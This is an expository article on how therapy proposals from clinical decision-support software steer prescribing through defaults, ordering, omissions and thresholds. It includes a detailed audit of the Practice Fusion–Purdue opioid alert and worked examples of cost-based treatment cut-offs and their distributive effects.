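# Choice Architecture in Therapy Proposals from Clinical Decision-Support Systems

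## What therapy proposals are and how their presentation steers choice

A clinical decision-support system is software that uses a patient's data to give clinicians alerts, risk estimates or suggestions. It may run on fixed rules, a statistical model or a language model. Output that names one or more treatments for a particular patient is a therapy proposal. Every proposal presents a certain number of treatments in a certain order and wording, and one may already be selected. Behavioural researchers call this arrangement choice architecture. It can change what physicians prescribe and what patients accept even when the medical facts on the screen stay the same. Where treatments differ in price, or there are too few beds or appointments, it also affects who gets care.

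### The kinds of system

The simplest kind of therapy proposal is the order set, a prepared list of orders for a common situation. A physician admitting a patient with pneumonia opens the pneumonia set in the electronic health record, finds antibiotics, fluids and blood tests on one page with some already ticked, and signs the orders. An order set applies a decision someone made in advance and involves no prediction.

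Alerts pop up and interrupt work when data in the record meet some condition. Most often they warn about a drug interaction, but some recommend a drug. The notorious example is Practice Fusion, which gave physicians a free record system. Zimmerman recounts in *Clinical Decision Support Systems* that the opioid maker Purdue Pharma paid the company to create alerts that favoured its product, and the software produced 230 million of them between 2016 and 2019. Practice Fusion settled with the US authorities in 2020 for $145 million.

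Other systems link a risk score to an action. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, can cause strokes, and physicians estimate that risk by adding up points for factors such as age, high blood pressure, diabetes and an earlier stroke. Software can add up the points and propose an anti-clotting drug once the score reaches a threshold. The points come from statistics, but whoever set the threshold made a single judgement for all patients about how much stroke risk justifies a drug that can cause bleeding.

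Treatment rankings order several therapies by expected benefit or another measure. For instance, IBM's former Watson for Oncology classified cancer treatments as recommended, for consideration or not recommended.

The newest kind is the language model that answers clinicians' questions. In *OpenEvidence*, Martyniuk and McNeil (2026) describe the product of that name, the best-known American one, as a search aid. The clinician types a question in ordinary language, which can include details of the patient's case, and gets a written answer with references.

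Any of these can give prescriptive advice, which is an instruction ("start the drug"), or descriptive advice, which is a finding or a risk ("yearly stroke risk 4%") given without a recommended action. British doctors often start using generative AI on their own initiative but get diagnostic and decision-support systems through their workplace, according to *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine*, published by the medical regulator, the GMC. A hospital can therefore configure its order sets but may not know which chatbot its physicians consult.

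### How many clinicians use them to choose treatment

Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published a study in JAMA on October 15, 2026, of about 271 million questions that clinicians sent to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. The questions came from 952,008 verified US clinicians, 556,200 of them physicians (Nonalgorithmic, *When the answer will be there*, 2026). Treatment and management accounted for 33.1% of the questions, and diagnosis for 13.9%. The study does not support the October 2026 headline that drew on it, *950,000 Clinicians Rely on AI for Treatment Decisions* (Yesil, 2026), because the 952,008 figure includes every clinician in the study, whatever they asked.

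That is still a lot of treatment advice. Over the period, monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265, and the average number of questions per user rose from 18.0 to 39.5 a month. If the one-third share holds for the average user, about 13 of those monthly questions are about treatment. Some of these will be general questions about a dose or a guideline, which don't produce a therapy proposal in the strict sense.

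The count has some weaknesses. Jena's team used a language model to sort the questions by purpose, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Iamedicale's French-language article *OpenEvidence* (2026) notes that three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence and that the JAMA Network licenses content to the platform. Those ties probably matter little for a tally of questions. They would matter more for a claim that the answers were right or that patients did better, but the study didn't measure accuracy or patient outcomes.

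Surveys mostly cover physicians' use of AI in general. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that more than half of US physicians surveyed by the professional network Doximity said they use AI daily. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% used at least one application in their practice early in the year. Its headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure what their practice offers. Physicians used AI for summaries of research and standards of care (39%), for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%), and for help with diagnosis (17%). None of these categories covers only the choice of treatment, although a summary of the standard of care for a given disease comes close.

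British figures are lower and a year older. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) reports that a quarter of general practitioners surveyed in 2025 used generative AI in clinical work. Of those users, 24% used it for treatment or referrals, or about 6% of all respondents, according to Uppsala University's *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2025). The result was similar in a separate survey, in which 28% of 2,108 GPs used AI in practice, according to the Nuffield Trust's *AI*. Its companion piece, *How are GPs using AI?*, adds that 28% of the 597 who listed their tasks used it to support clinical decisions, which is roughly 8% of the whole sample.

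All these numbers leave out most of the older software. A physician who signs an order set every morning probably wouldn't report that as using AI, and the GMC found that many doctors were unsure which of their tools counted as AI. Therapy proposals are therefore more widespread than any survey of AI use suggests, though nobody has established by how much.

### Choice architecture, nudges and defaults

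In an invented case, a 58-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes takes metformin, the usual first tablet, but her blood sugar is still too high. Her physician could add an older tablet that costs very little, or a weekly injection that also lowers her weight but costs many times as much. Both options are medically defensible, and the physician's software has to present them in some way.

Choice architecture is the way someone selects, orders, words and presets the options for the person who decides. Jesse and Jannach (2020) explain in *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems* that it is never neutral, because any screen layout puts the options in some order and so influences people even when the designer would rather not. Their literature survey found 87 separate mechanisms, from setting defaults to citing what other people chose.

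A nudge is a feature of the choice architecture that shifts decisions predictably without removing options or changing financial incentives much. Thaler and Sunstein, who popularized the term in 2008, added that a nudge should help people decide better than they otherwise would. Jesse and Jannach note that, read strictly, this condition excludes an airline website that steers customers towards extras they don't need. It would also exclude Practice Fusion's opioid alerts. Fasih (2020), in *Behavioral Psychology in Medicine*, uses a looser sense, which requires only that the influence be predictable and the options stay open. The looser sense is more useful for auditing software, because a ticked box can influence a physician regardless of what its designer intended.

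Ranking and omission also count as nudges. Listing the injection second makes it less likely to be chosen. If the software shows only the tablet, Jesse and Jannach would call this a hiding nudge, though they add that filtering an option out entirely conflicts with definitions of nudging that require free choice. In a clinic, whether the choice remains free depends on who is choosing. The physician knows that the injection exists and can still prescribe it, but the patient may never have heard of it and so cannot choose it unless someone mentions it.

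A default is the option that takes effect or stays selected unless someone changes it. The top option in a ranking is a default only if it is also preselected. A chatbot's written answer usually contains no default, because nothing happens to the patient until a clinician enters an order. Defaults can strongly influence prescribing. Fasih reports that changing a default in the health record at the University of Pennsylvania raised generic prescribing from 75% to 98%. Under active choice, nothing is preselected and the physician must pick an option before going on. This removes the default but keeps the order and wording of the options, and it takes the physician a moment with every patient.

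Framing means presenting the same facts in different words or formats. "Ninety of 100 patients are alive after five years" and "ten of 100 patients die within five years" describe the same operation, but readers may react to them differently.

A clinician overrides the system by departing from its proposal or default. Overrides are common, at least with warnings. Zimmerman quotes a finding that clinicians ignore safety notifications between 49% and 96% of the time, so it would be wrong to assume that physicians simply do what the system suggests.

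### Why defaults hold

Researchers usually give three explanations, which are compatible with one another.

Defaults persist partly because changing them takes effort. To replace the preselected tablet with the injection, the physician may have to open a menu, search for the drug, enter a dose and perhaps type a reason. This takes seconds, but he does it many times a day. Fatigue plausibly strengthens the effect. Fasih mentions that primary care clinicians become more likely to prescribe antibiotics for respiratory infections towards the end of a clinic day, which she interprets as a sign of decision fatigue. If effort were the only reason, a default that a single click could undo would have little influence.

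Another explanation is that a default looks like a recommendation. A physician who sees a tick beside the tablet may assume that a pharmacy committee weighed the evidence. Often he will be right, and then it is reasonable to rely on the committee's work. He will be wrong if the tick was set because of a purchasing contract, or if it came with the vendor's software and nobody at the hospital reviewed it. If this explanation is correct, physicians should follow the default less often once they learn who set it and have reason to doubt the motive.

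The last explanation is that the default serves as a reference point. People tend to judge options as gains and losses from wherever they start, and losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size. Switching from a preselected tablet to the injection means giving up low cost and simplicity in return for weight loss, while switching from a preselected injection to the tablet means giving up the weight loss to save money. In both cases the physician gives more weight to what would be lost, although the drugs are the same. This could keep physicians with the default even if switching were effortless and everyone knew that a coin toss had set it. It is less clear how well the idea applies to medicine, since the physician is choosing for somebody else. He may still feel that a bad outcome would be his fault if he had departed from the default, but not if he had kept it.

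The remedy depends on why physicians keep the default. Reducing the number of clicks helps if they keep it because changing it takes effort. Fewer clicks do little if physicians take the tick for expert advice, in which case the remedy is to tell them where the default came from.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. Suppose the software proposes a higher dose of metformin, but a laboratory result from the same morning shows that the patient's kidneys now function too poorly for the drug. A physician who raises the dose anyway, with that result one click away, may be showing automation bias. Relying on the machine when it is right, or when no available information contradicts it, is not a bias. Automation bias can also lead a physician to overlook a problem because no alert appeared.

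Automation bias is easy to confuse with a default effect because both end with the physician doing what the system proposed. A default effect comes from a preselected option, so even a paper form with a box already ticked can produce it. Automation bias comes from trust in an automated source and can occur without a preset, for example when a physician follows a chatbot's answer but must write the whole order himself. One way to separate the two is to remove the tick from a proposed dose increase and leave the text unchanged. If physicians stop raising the dose, the preset was causing the increases. If they still raise it against the laboratory result, automation bias is the more likely cause. The two effects overlap when physicians read a tick as the computer's considered advice.

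Zimmerman suspects that automation bias explains the influence of the opioid alerts, which listed opioids as equal options alongside exercise, cognitive behavioural therapy and non-opioid painkillers. This is plausible, but she offers no measurement, and being listed may have been enough to make opioids look like a standard option. The risk should be greatest where clinicians are least able to check the answer. In the JAMA study, the share of questions outside the asker's own specialty ranged from 35% for oncologists to 88% for emergency physicians.

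### From single choices to who gets care

A distributive decision affects how limited money, time, beds, drugs or organs are shared among patients. Choosing between the cheap tablet and the costly injection is a distributive decision, although it rarely feels like one during a consultation.

Suppose the woman's insurer publishes a rule that it pays for the injection only if a patient also has heart disease. Her physician tells her about the rule, and she can object or appeal. This is explicit rationing, in which the payer limits care because of cost and states both the rule and the reason. Now suppose there is no such rule. The physician thinks the injection would help her but, with his practice's drug budget in mind, mentions only the tablet. She goes home without knowing that there was a choice. This is implicit rationing, the withholding of beneficial care because of cost or scarcity without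 stating the rule or the reason. Whether either kind can be fair is an ethical question. Software changes the scale and pattern of rationing.

In another invented example, ten physicians each treat 100 such patients. Five offer the injection to 80 patients each and five to 40 each, so 600 of the 1,000 patients get the offer, and who gets it depends largely on whose practice they happened to join. The group then installs software that proposes the injection for patients with heart disease on record and preselects the tablet for the rest. If 600 patients have heart disease on record and every physician follows the proposals, 400 patients still go without the offer. But the software has systematised the decision by replacing ten physicians' varying judgements with one rule for every patient it reaches. Some patients of the physicians who offered the injection more often can now miss out, while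 some patients of the other physicians can gain.

A distributive effect intensifies when it becomes larger or when the differences between groups widen. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 patients moved to the area recently and have incomplete records. Under the old habits, 80 of them went without, the same 40% as everyone else. The software treats a missing entry as no heart disease, so now all 200 go without, compared with 200 of the other 800 patients, or 25%. The total is still 400, but the gap between the groups has grown from zero to 75 percentage points. An administrator who later tightened the rule to save money could also raise the total in all ten practices by the next morning with one edit.

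Real physicians would override some of these proposals, so the actual shift would depend on how often they accepted the default. Systematising also has an advantage, because people can read, test and argue about a written rule, which is hard to do with ten private habits. A practice that published its rule would make implicit rationing explicit. If the rule stays in a settings file, each physician sees a sensible-looking proposal for the patient in front of him, and nobody sees the pattern across all 400 patients.

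## Listing the design choices inside a proposal

Few people notice a rule in a settings file, because few have a reason to open the file. An auditor can uncover the rule by taking apart a single proposal and listing every design choice in it. Eight elements cover most of what reaches the clinician.

| Element | Question to ask | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which entries in the record make the proposal appear, and which patients can never set it off? | Rule logic and thresholds in the configuration files |
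| Treatments on offer | Who compiled the list, and from what source? | Order catalogue, cited guideline, list of drugs the hospital stocks or the insurer covers |
| Omissions | Which reasonable options, including no treatment, can never appear? | The guideline itself, compared with the list line by line |
| Grouping and order | Which treatments share a line, and what puts one above another? | Display settings, ranking formula |
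| Preselection | Which drug, dose or duration already has a tick or a value? | Default values in the order set, log of changes |
| Wording | What does the clinician read about benefits, harms and cost? | Text templates; for a language model, its standing instructions (the system prompt) |
| Effort | How many steps does it take to accept, and how many to do something else? | A test account with an invented patient |
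| Inaction | What happens if the clinician closes the window? | Workflow settings, then the same test account |

The trigger is easy to underrate because a physician is unlikely to notice an alert that doesn't appear. Suppose the software proposes a second drug for the invented woman with diabetes after two high test results. A patient who skips her tests never gets a proposal. So the auditor should check both the threshold and how the rule treats missing entries.

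Omissions are the hardest to find because no file lists them. One method is to have a clinician write down the reasonable options before anyone opens the software. For this woman they might be a higher dose of metformin, the cheap tablet, the weekly injection, a diet and exercise programme, or no change and another test in three months. If the software can show only the tablet and the injection, somebody should explain why the other three are missing. A committee may have judged them inferior, or nobody may have thought of them. Designers probably forget "no change" most often, since it has no drug code and generates no order.

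Grouping can matter as much as order. If six brands of a tablet each have their own line and all the injections share one, the tablet fills most of the screen even though nobody ranked it first. A menu that doesn't preselect a drug can still contain defaults. For example, it may fill in a 30-day supply and three refills as soon as the physician picks a drug.

An auditor can't easily tell from documents how much effort it takes to depart from a proposal, or what happens if the physician does nothing. The auditor has to log in, click through the screens as a physician would, and count the steps for each kind of departure separately, because switching to another listed drug may take one click while prescribing an unlisted one may take ten. If the physician closes the window, the alert may be gone for good or may come back at the next visit. In some designs, an order goes ahead unless somebody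 cancels it.

Listing the design choices in a proposal usually takes more than one person. The law firm Bricker Graydon's *EHR vendor Practice Fusion agrees to $145 million settlement* advises practices to review the logic of their alerts with IT staff, clinicians and the vendor. This makes sense because IT staff can read the configuration, clinicians can compare it with the guideline, and the vendor knows who paid for a feature and who may edit it. A language model has no fixed menu, so the auditor has to work out the options it usually lists from repeated test questions.

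Some developers publish their designs. ISMP Canada's *Safer Decisions Save Lives* gives functional specifications for software meant to improve adherence to guidelines when physicians prescribe opioids. *Clinical Decision Support for Chronic Pain Management and Shared Decision-Making IG*, from the US federal health research agency AHRQ, describes an effort to provide decision support for chronic pain in a standardised, publicly shareable form. A buyer can ask a commercial vendor for a comparable document, and a refusal is worth recording.

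### The Practice Fusion pain alert, element by element

Practice Fusion's opioid alert is a good case to practise on because the company had to admit how the alert came about. In January 2020 it accepted the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020) as true and gave up the right to dispute it if prosecutors later took the case to court. The statement refers to the drug maker only as "Pharma Co. X", but prosecutors named Purdue Pharma later that year when they charged that company in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2020).

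In 2013, the two companies had initially discussed a tool to check whether a patient was suitable for long-term opioids, including whether the patient had a history of substance abuse. They dropped that idea and built an alert to sell more extended-release opioids, which act for longer than immediate-release opioids and carry a greater risk of overdose. Purdue sold three extended-release opioids, including OxyContin.

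A chain of three alerts went live in July 2016. The first encouraged clinicians to record a pain score from zero to ten. The second suggested a questionnaire about how bad the pain was and how it affected the patient's life if the patient had two scores of four or more within three months, or a diagnosis of chronic pain. The third called for a follow-up plan after two scores of four or more within four months, or once a patient with chronic pain had completed the questionnaire. A clinician who complied with one alert supplied data that could trigger the next.

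The threshold of four out of ten was well below the level of pain for which Purdue's leading product was approved. Its label reserved it for pain severe enough to need daily, round-the-clock, long-term opioid treatment when alternatives were inadequate. The two scores also didn't have to concern the same problem. A hypothetical man who rated a sprained ankle at five in March and a toothache at four in May would qualify for a follow-up plan whose options included opioids.

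That menu had ten entries in alphabetical order, as prosecutors showed in their charges against Practice Fusion, also titled the U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2020):

- adjuvant drugs, such as topical agents
- biofeedback
- education
- interventional or nerve-stimulation therapy
- non-opioid painkillers
- non-drug treatment, such as physical therapy
- opioid therapy
- "pain resolved"
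- referral to a pain specialist
- surgery

The companies took the treatments from an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and added opioids. The article was a poor source for such a list because it carried a warning that it was not meant as clinical instruction on treating chronic pain. It also described the benefits of opioids for chronic pain as "much more questionable" than for acute pain.

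The omissions are more revealing than the entries. The alert included none of the precautions against misuse that the same article listed in a table, such as screening questionnaires for addiction risk, urine tests and checks of the state's prescription database. The menu also had no entry for continuing as before. The only way to record that the patient needed nothing further was "Pain resolved", which didn't fit someone whose pain persisted but was tolerable.

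The order of the options is unlikely to have helped Purdue, because alphabetical order put opioids seventh, below the non-opioid painkillers and physical therapy. The grouping helped more, because a single line read "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)". In March 2016, four months before the launch, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had recommended trying non-opioid treatment first for chronic pain. If physicians started an opioid, they were to choose an immediate-release one, and to consider an extended-release opioid only after the patient had taken an immediate-release one daily for at least a week. Staff at both companies read this guideline while they were designing the alert. The menu turned the three steps into one flat list, which put extended-release opioids "on equal footing" with every other option, even for patients who had never taken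 an opioid.

The remaining elements don't appear to favor opioids. The court documents describe no preselected treatment. The entries named kinds of treatment, with a few examples, and gave no benefits or harms for any of them, including opioids. According to the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors*, one click then produced the treatment plan. A plan is not a prescription, and nothing in the documents suggests that the software ordered a drug if the physician ignored the alert.

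The documents don't include the number of clicks needed to dismiss the alert, and only a test account can show that kind of detail. Asking users is a poor substitute. The newspaper interviewed an Atlanta dermatologist who had used the system for five years and couldn't recall seeing such an alert. She may never have received one, or she may have dismissed it without thinking.

### Who made the choices, and for how much

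Purdue's marketing staff helped shape nearly every clinical element. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's charges against Purdue, the company's director of eMarketing, who wasn't a physician, helped define chronic pain for the alert, chose the questionnaire with the marketing team and had to approve the clinical logic. A marketing executive asked for a box labelled "Extended Release Opioid initiated", hoping it would make prescribers reconsider the therapy. Physicians at both companies approved the result. One of them, at Purdue, had written in April 2016 that he was concerned the questionnaire could increase the use of extended-release opioids, and that the company couldn't appear to be directing therapy.

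An auditor could have learned a good deal from the contract by reading past its assurances. In it the companies declared that the project would follow national guidelines and wouldn't encourage the use of Purdue's products. But the contract also identified Purdue as the source of the money and set fees of $144,600 for a retrospective analysis and $815,100 for work on the alert, $959,700 in all. It provided for messages about the alert to clinicians who prescribed immediate-release opioids or anti-inflammatory painkillers, and Purdue hoped to convert patients taking those drugs. An auditor who then compared the menu with the CDC guideline would have seen that the declaration was false.

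A Practice Fusion employee estimated that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 additional patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in opioid revenue, or 5.8 to 7.8 times its outlay. He told colleagues to leave the return on investment out of the written proposal and explain it to the client in person. Purdue's marketers estimated that 22,500 patients would switch to extended-release drugs, but that the return would be only two to one, and later 1.31 to one. Both companies expected the alert to be profitable, but such different numbers suggest that neither knew how much the menu would influence prescribing.

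Practice Fusion removed the alert in spring 2019. The 230 million alerts counted by then include every step in the chain, so an unknown share of them were only requests to record a pain score, with no treatment menu.

Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), prosecutors suspended the charges for three years and agreed to seek their dismissal if Practice Fusion kept to the terms. The $145 million settlement consisted of a $25.4 million criminal fine, the forfeited $959,700 and $118.6 million to settle civil claims. The civil part also covered allegations that the company took payments for thirteen other sponsored alerts and made false statements to get its software certified. The company admitted neither. It had already removed all alerts that drug companies had paid for. An independent body now had to approve any new sponsored alerts, and the company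 had to publish the underlying documents. More than 400 of them went online, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History*.

Purdue pleaded guilty in November 2020 to conspiring to pay illegal kickbacks and to other offences. Its chairman admitted in court that one purpose of the prompt was to raise sales of extended-release opioids, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies*.

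### Whether the alert changed prescribing

Practice Fusion's admission of the alert's purpose doesn't establish that the alert increased prescriptions. Under a heading that attributes additional prescriptions to the alert, the U.S. Department of Justice's statement of facts offers one comparison, which is that clinicians who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't. In their charges, prosecutors inferred from this difference that the alerts had led to tens of thousands of extra prescriptions. Practice Fusion never conceded this claim, and its agreement with the department expressly excludes it from the company's admissions unless the company breaks the terms. Bricker Graydon nevertheless presents the extra prescriptions as an established result.

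The comparison is weak evidence that the alerts increased opioid prescribing. Nobody has reported that clinicians were randomly assigned to receive the alerts, and the trigger itself made the groups different. The second and third alerts appeared for patients with repeated pain scores or chronic pain, so a clinician with many such patients would have seen more alerts and would probably have prescribed more opioids even without them. An internal Purdue document from October 2016 mentions a "test group" and a "control group" of clinicians. A comparison between those groups would be far more convincing if the companies formed them at random, but the charges don't describe how they were formed.

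Practice Fusion also compared prescribing before and after the launch. In December 2016, when the alerts had reached 97,000 clinicians and 7.5 million patients, it told Purdue that prescriptions were shifting from immediate-release to extended-release opioids, most of all in emergency medicine, orthopaedics and pain medicine. This is somewhat better evidence, because the CDC had just advised the opposite, so one would expect the background trend to run the other way. But the charts showed relative shares, and the extended-release share also rises if physicians cut back on immediate-release drugs faster, even if extended-release prescribing does not increase.

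On a conference poster, the two companies reported that the proportion of care plans with opioid therapy fell from 33.1% to 20.2%, which seems to contradict the prosecutors. The U.S. Department of Justice objects in its charges that the poster counted entries in plans instead of prescriptions and didn't cover extended-release drugs. The proportion can also fall even as the number of plans with opioids rises, because the alerts led clinicians to record thousands more plans a month. In an invented example, if the number of plans doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 while the opioid share falls from 33.1% to 20.2%, the number of plans with opioids rises from 331 to 404.

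The company was able to improve its measurement. In June 2016, after the Purdue physician again raised concerns, it changed its analysis plan to stop focusing on switches to extended-release drugs and extra prescriptions of its own products, but it left the triggers and the menu unchanged.

The alert probably increased prescriptions of extended-release opioids, but nobody can say with confidence by how much. Even by the prosecutors' account, the effect per alert was tiny. An extra 50,000 prescriptions would amount to one for every 4,600 alerts. No physician could have noticed an effect that small in their own practice, which is a reason to inspect the design of such software instead of waiting for users to complain.

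### Steering with nothing preselected

Purdue paid almost $1 million for a menu that listed its drugs for every patient who reached the third alert, in the same format as physical therapy. The drugs had no tick beside them, no favourable position and no word of praise. But including them and presenting them as equal to the other options can each steer the choice. A place on the list, like a tick, can be mistaken for a recommendation. Where experts have ranked the options, showing them as equals discards the ranking and raises the option they put last.

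A different menu, also without a default, could have followed the CDC's advice. It would list non-opioid treatments first and immediate-release opioids second, and show extended-release opioids only if the record contained at least a week of daily opioid use. An auditor who looked only for preselected boxes would find nothing wrong with either version. But the alternative relies on complete records. If a patient in severe, continuous pain had received her earlier prescriptions from another hospital, the menu would omit the extended-release option, and her physician would have to think of it himself.

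## Working out who gains and who goes without

After listing the design choices that steer physicians, an auditor still needs to work out who loses by them. That depends largely on the cut-off at which the software starts to propose a treatment. Besides medical facts, the cut-off can reflect a monetary value placed on a patient's health, or a judgement about how much this patient should give up for the sake of others. To check for these, the auditor can calculate where the cut-off would lie if only the patient's own health counted and compare it with the software's cut-off. The auditor can then identify which patients fall between the two and where the savings go.

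### Deriving the treatment threshold

In 1975 Pauker and Kassirer asked how probable a disease must be before treating it does more good than harm on average. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues explain in *The threshold model revisited* (2018) that the answer depends on how the benefit to patients with the disease compares with the harm to patients without it. The same reasoning applies to the chance that a patient will respond to a therapy.

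Call that chance p. A patient who responds gains B, and a patient who doesn't respond loses H through side effects. Health economists usually count both in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. The average result of treating one patient is pB − (1 − p)H, which is above zero when

p > H / (B + H).

So far money plays no part. Now suppose that the therapy costs C per patient, whether or not it works. Subtracting euros from health requires a price k, the most that the payer will spend for one QALY. Dividing C by k gives the health that the same money should be able to buy elsewhere. The therapy is worth its cost when pB − (1 − p)H − C/k is above zero. Collecting the terms with p gives p(B + H) > H + C/k, and therefore

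p > (H + C/k) / (B + H).

Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, reach an equivalent threshold by subtracting the cost from the benefit of treating a sick patient and adding that cost to the loss from treating a healthy one.

In an invented example, responders gain half a QALY (B = 0.5), non-responders lose about 18 days in full health (H = 0.05), the therapy costs €5,000 (C) and the payer's price is €50,000 per QALY (k). The threshold probability of response is 0.05/0.55, or 9.1%, if only health counts. The cost term C/k is 0.1, which raises the threshold to 0.15/0.55, or 27.3%. A patient with a 20% chance of responding would gain 0.06 QALYs on average, or about three weeks in full health. Software with the higher threshold doesn't suggest the therapy for her, and neither she nor her physician sees the cost term that excluded it.

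Suppose 200 patients fall between the two thresholds, with an average 18% chance of responding to the therapy. Without it, the group loses 9.8 QALYs, and 36 of them would have responded. The payer saves €1 million, which at its own price of €50,000 per QALY should buy 20 QALYs for other people. The rule can therefore be defended as producing about twice as much health as it gives up, but only if the payer spends the savings on care that yields a QALY for each €50,000. If the savings leave the health system, the 200 patients bear the loss without any benefit to other patients.

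The price k is a policy choice that strongly affects the threshold. The Dutch National Healthcare Institute uses values between €20,000 and €80,000 per QALY, according to *Cost-Effectiveness of Metoclopramide, Paracetamol, and Ceftriaxone for the Prevention of Infections* (2026). At €80,000 the invented therapy needs a 20.5% chance of response, and at €20,000 it needs 54.5%.

The formula doesn't suit every treatment. When a drug prevents a second blood clot, the clot is both the disease and the outcome, so the formula would count it twice. For such treatments, Djulbegovic and colleagues calculate the threshold by dividing the harm of treatment by the share of events it prevents. If a drug causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of clots (invented numbers), it is worth taking when the risk of a clot exceeds 2.5%, assuming a bleed and a clot are equally bad. For a patient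 who dreads a bleed twice as much as a clot, the threshold doubles to 5%. Even without a cost term, then, the threshold depends on how someone weighs the two harms.

### Reading a cut-off backwards

An auditor who opens a settings file will usually find only the cut-off, 0.273, and not B, H, C and k. If he can get estimates of benefit and harm from the trials, he can solve the formula for the missing term: C/k = p(B + H) − H, which here gives 0.1. This result is a reason to ask whether the designer included a price, but it doesn't prove it. A designer who ignored cost but put the harm at 0.19 instead of 0.05 would have arrived at almost the same cut-off. The auditor can only learn which happened from the design documents or the person who wrote them.

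*Using machine learning to guide targeted and locally-tailored empiric antibiotic prescribing* (2018) recommends working backward from the cut-off to the trade-off it implies when nobody can put a figure on the costs. The study used data from a Cambodian children's hospital to predict when the usual antibiotic, ceftriaxone, would fail. With a cut-off of 21%, the model identified all 15 patients with resistant infections in the test data, but it would also have recommended a second-line drug for 14 of the 33 who didn't need one. Under the threshold formula, this cut-off treats one missed resistant infection as about as bad as four unnecessary second-line courses (0.79/0.21 = 3.8). Clinicians can debate that ratio much more easily than the cut-off itself.

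### The same default for two groups

Software can divide patients even without a threshold. In a second invented example, an outspoken group and a quiet group each have 100 patients, 60 of whom want the costly therapy. When a physician proposes the cheap one, everyone who asks for the costly one gets it. In the outspoken group, 80% of those who want it ask, but only 40% do in the quiet group, perhaps because its patients speak the language less well or are used to deferring to doctors.

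| How physicians proceed | Outspoken group receiving the costly therapy | Quiet group receiving it |
|---|---|---|
| All ask each patient | 60 | 60 |
| Half ask, half start from the cheap therapy | 54 | 42 |
| Software presets the cheap therapy for everyone | 48 | 24 |
| Software presets the costly therapy for everyone | 68 | 84 |

Suppose physicians were evenly split between the two therapies before the software arrived. Presetting the cheap therapy gives all patients the same starting point, but it reduces the number who receive the costly therapy from 96 to 72 and doubles the gap between the groups from 12 to 24 percentage points. This happens even though the software has no information about who belongs to which group. Presetting the costly therapy doesn't solve the problem either, because 24 patients in the quiet group then receive a treatment they didn't want, compared with eight in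 the outspoken group.

Something similar happened with donor kidneys in the United States. Heinrichs (2023), in *Hammer or Measuring Tape?*, recounts that the original policy aimed for the most QALYs per organ and therefore gave weight to tissue matching. Most donors were white and tissue types differ between populations, so people of colour received fewer transplants, although the procedure did not consider ethnic background. Giving tissue matching less weight can correct this, but yields somewhat less health per organ. Because reading a rule isn't enough to reveal such effects, an auditor should run it on old records and count the results by group before anyone uses it.

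### One boy and three points of view

People can agree about a patient's chances and still disagree about treatment. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, illustrate this with growth hormone. They regard treatment as uncontroversial for an eight-year-old who has very little of the hormone and a mutation that explains why. The harder case is a 14-year-old at the tenth percentile for height with no known cause. His hormone level peaked at 8 in a stimulation test, which is below the normal cutoff of 10 in the United States but above the cutoff of 7 used in many other countries. Two years of daily injections might make him two centimetres taller, or not taller at all. The boy may think even the possibility is worth it, while his endocrinologist may worry more about rare side effects, and the insurer has to pay. They may accept the same p in the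 formula but differ over B, H and k.

Yu and colleagues described the boy to GPT-4, then a leading language model, and told it to take the perspective of the treating physician, the insurance company and the parents in turn. They present the exchange as an illustration of how strongly users can steer such a model. It involved only one case and a model that others have long since replaced, so it doesn't show which way current models lean when nobody assigns them a role. But an auditor should still take from it that one sentence in a system prompt can have the same effect as a cost term, even though there is no number to find.

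Much simpler software can raise the same problem. Physicians estimate kidney function with a short equation, and the result helps determine drug doses and whether a patient qualifies for a transplant. Until 2021, guidelines recommended a version that adjusted for whether the patient was Black. The adjustment made the estimate more accurate against the reference measurement, but it could also delay Black patients' access to transplants. Whoever chose accuracy as the only goal therefore also made a choice about who would wait longer for a kidney, probably without meaning to. Hospitals began to object in 2020, partly because of this risk, and a national task force then recommended an equation without race.

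### Antibiotics and patients who aren't ill yet

With antibiotics, the scarce resource is the drugs' future effectiveness. Each course favours resistant bacteria, so restraint today protects people who will fall ill later. Physicians worry more about the patient in front of them, which leads them to prescribe unnecessarily broad drugs, according to the review *Artificial intelligence for improving decision-making in bacterial infection management* (2025).

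Diamant, Baruch and colleagues (2021), in *A game theoretic approach reveals that discretizing clinical information can reduce antibiotic misuse*, modeled the conflict mathematically. In their model, two physicians draw on the same antibiotic, and each use makes it less effective for both. Even if each physician cares about all his own patients, present and future, he ignores the damage to his colleague's patients. Both therefore always prescribe more than would be best for patients as a whole.

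The proposed remedy is a form of choice architecture in which the software shows the physician only whether the probability of a bacterial infection is "high" or "low", not the exact figure. A physician who knows that a patient is just below the cut-off has a strong reason to treat anyway. If the software shows only "low", the physician has to consider the average patient in that category, who probably doesn't need the drug. Mathematically, restraint is stable if the infection rates of the two categories differ by at least as much as the overall infection rate. In records of 1,202 young children hospitalised with respiratory infections, this worked for any cut-off of 54.6% or higher.

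That means a child with a 50% chance of a bacterial infection would appear as "low". The parents would presumably want the physician to know the real number. Diamant and colleagues point out that doctors already use many scores that sort patients into a few categories, and that simpler information may help them decide. But simplifying a number because physicians find it hard to use is different from withholding it because they would use it for their patient. The proposal is also untested on real physicians, who can examine the child and form their own estimate.

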